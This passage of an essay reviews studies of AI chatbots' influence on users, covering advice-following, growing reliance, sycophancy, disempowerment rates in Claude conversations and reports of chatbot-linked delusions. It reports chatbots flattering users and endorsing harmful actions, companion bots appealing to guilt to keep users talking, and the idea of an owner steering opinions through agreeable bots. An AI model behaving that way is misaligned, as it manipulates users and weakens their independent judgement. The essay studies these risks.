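In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% said they had followed the advice even when it was high-stakes. Giving the AI access to personal information about the user slightly raised the share who said they had followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

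These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. They rest on people's own reports, and someone who already meant to see a doctor could truthfully say they had followed advice to see one. The researchers' safety checks also kept the advice sensible. Following it brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. A better test of influence would use a problem with two equally good solutions, such as swimming or cycling for a bad knee, and have the AI recommend one at random. The effect of the recommendation would be the difference in how many people took up swimming between those advised to swim and those advised to cycle.

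An assistant could build much of its users' trust through personal advice. According to the University of Michigan, health, careers, relationships and personal finance account for 76% of the conversations in which people ask Claude for personal guidance. Some users told Claude they couldn't afford a professional, and they may have nobody else to check its answers with.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind of how reliance on a chatbot develops. It analysed 992 people who each spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing relationships with a chatbot. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third group's had no personal information. In all three groups, people felt a little closer to the chatbot each day, rated it as more competent and became more willing to take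 its advice. Personalisation didn't make them feel closer to it, and on the first day it made them less willing to accept advice, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous for the chatbot to know them already.

After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. This seems similar to Barnes's assistant test, except that it measures comfort rather than trust. People may prefer to tell a machine about an embarrassing problem because it won't gossip, but still be more likely to believe a friend.

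Comfort with asking people for advice also fell in two of the groups, though not among those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this chatbot seemed more like a machine and so was a less natural substitute for a person. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to the AI. The analysis also covered only those who finished all five days, which leaves out anyone who disliked the experience enough to quit.

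### Flattery and entrenchment

A company that wants to keep its chatbot's users has a reason to make the chatbot agree with them, which makes it harder for the chatbot to change their minds. Barnes expected assistants trained on users' approval to give good arguments for what the user already thought and poor versions of the other side. Chatbots do seem to be very agreeable. *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (Lachman, 2026) cites preliminary research in which AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more than other people did, even when the actions could cause harm. In HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), Myra Cheng, who led a study of this in *Science*, says that by default "AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong".

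Flattery can affect how people treat others. Akbulut and colleagues summarise experiments by Cheng's team in which flattering advice made people less inclined to behave considerately in a conflict. They also cite work by Lujain Ibrahim and others in which people who used a flattering AI over time became less satisfied with their dealings with other people. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister and is already reluctant to make up might therefore be even less willing to do so after talking to a chatbot.

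Most persuasion experiments would miss this kind of influence, because the average opinion can stay the same while supporters and opponents move further apart. Researchers would have to analyse the two sides separately and ask how confident people felt in their views and how willing they were to hear the other side.

A flattering chatbot would be a poor tool for a campaign that wants to win over opponents, but it could help the campaign keep its supporters or get them to vote. The chatbot's owner could also have it agree with users on what they care about and steer them on subjects where they have no firm opinion.

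There is some evidence that flattery helps with steering. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the odds that the AI would change a person's mind were about two and a half times as high when it flattered them in its first message. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may have been more common with people who were already easy to persuade. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, and was still very persuasive.

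### Lost independence in real conversations

Trials can't expose people to serious harm, so evidence about it has to come from ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might weaken a user's independent judgement. They looked for three risks: the user might form a distorted picture of reality, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values.

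Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the rate was considerably higher when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports rates of one in 1,300 conversations for distorted views of reality and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. If the risk were the same in every conversation, a heavy user who had ten a week would have about a one in three chance of at least one severe distortion of reality in a year. In practice, the cases probably cluster among people who keep returning to the same troubling subject, so fewer people would be affected, but each more often.

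The rates measure risk rather than harm, because the researchers judged the conversations from the text and didn't follow the users to see what they came to believe or do. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says the AI's influence in personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. That is plausible, but Anthropic is judging its own product.

More worryingly, users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. A company that trains its model on such ratings may unintentionally make the problem worse. Similarly, first impressions in Kirk and colleagues' trial overstated how much people would like a warm chatbot a month later. Companies usually collect ratings of short conversations, where a warm chatbot has its greatest advantage.

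Some companion products may also hold on to users more deliberately. Lachman describes research in which chatbots responded to a goodbye by appealing to guilt or hinting that the user would miss something. This could lengthen a conversation and give the product's owner more time to persuade the user, but it isn't evidence that anyone's opinions changed. Appealing to guilt might even make persuasion less effective, since people in Google DeepMind's manipulation tests changed their views less often when the AI did this.

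### Delusions in long conversations

The most dramatic reports are of people who became seriously ill while using a chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues mention allegations that conversations with AI contributed to psychotic episodes and suicides, and Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits over the deaths of young users. In AI psychosis, someone may tell a chatbot about a grand discovery or a plot against them, get an encouraging reply, and return to the subject for weeks until it dominates their life.

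If such an account is accurate, it describes a deep change, because the person acts on the belief and may lose their job or family as a result. This is some evidence that conversation can produce deep change, at least in vulnerable people. Experiments could easily miss such cases. If one user in 10,000 became deluded, a trial with 2,000 people would most likely contain no cases at all.

But a case report can't show how common such changes are or whether the chatbot caused them. Suppose two in every 10,000 people develop psychosis each year for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be 200,000 a year, and many of them would discuss their delusions with the chatbot. Some would leave long transcripts in which the chatbot agreed with them, even if it had made no difference to their illness. Becoming unwell may also lead people to sleep less, withdraw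 from their friends and spend more time with a chatbot.

Transcripts can at least show who raised the idea first and whether the chatbot challenged it. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers could study what happens when a company changes its model. If an update makes the model much more agreeable, and psychiatric emergencies then rise among its users but not among users of a rival product, the update is a likely cause. Researchers would need medical records as well as transcripts, since people in crisis may stop using the chatbot.

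Even if chatbots cause some of these illnesses, they mostly strengthen ideas that users already had. A company that wanted its chatbot to convince thousands of people of one particular conspiracy theory would have a harder task, because each user would start with different fears. The cases are therefore better evidence of how flattery can affect a vulnerable person than of how much a company could change public opinion.

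### How far Barnes's two tests have been met

The table compares what each test requires with the best evidence so far.

| Requirement | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Companion: an emotional bond after some months | Mild attachment after four weeks of short sessions |
| Companion: as much influence on opinions as an opinionated partner | None from a trial of this length |
| Assistant: more trusted than friends on questions the user can't check | More persuasive than strangers on puzzles, and more comfortable to ask for advice |
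| Assistant: users let it filter their information and find it hard to leave | No trial has measured the effect on their views |

On this evidence, neither assistants nor companions have passed their tests, though assistants seem closer. In the puzzle experiments, people trusted an AI from their first conversation. People also say they follow AI advice on important matters, and they don't need to be lonely or think of the AI as a friend to do so. A companion's influence depends on a bond that has to form first, and only a minority of people currently look to AI for company.

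In both tests, trust might still not lead to influence over people's opinions. In the eight-week trial of a secretly steered assistant, people's political views hardly changed, but most of those who heard its arguments heard very few. We can therefore learn little from the trial about an assistant that discusses a subject every week with someone who values its opinion.

A trial comparing companions that take opposite sides would settle more of this, and it is feasible. With two groups of about 1,000 people, as many as Kirk and colleagues recruited, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.12 SD between the companions' effects. That is roughly the size of the effect that new textbooks had on Chinese students over three years. Keeping people in the trial for six months or more would be harder. They couldn't be paid to talk, because a companion that users abandon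 when it disagrees with them would fail Barnes's test, however persuasive it was.
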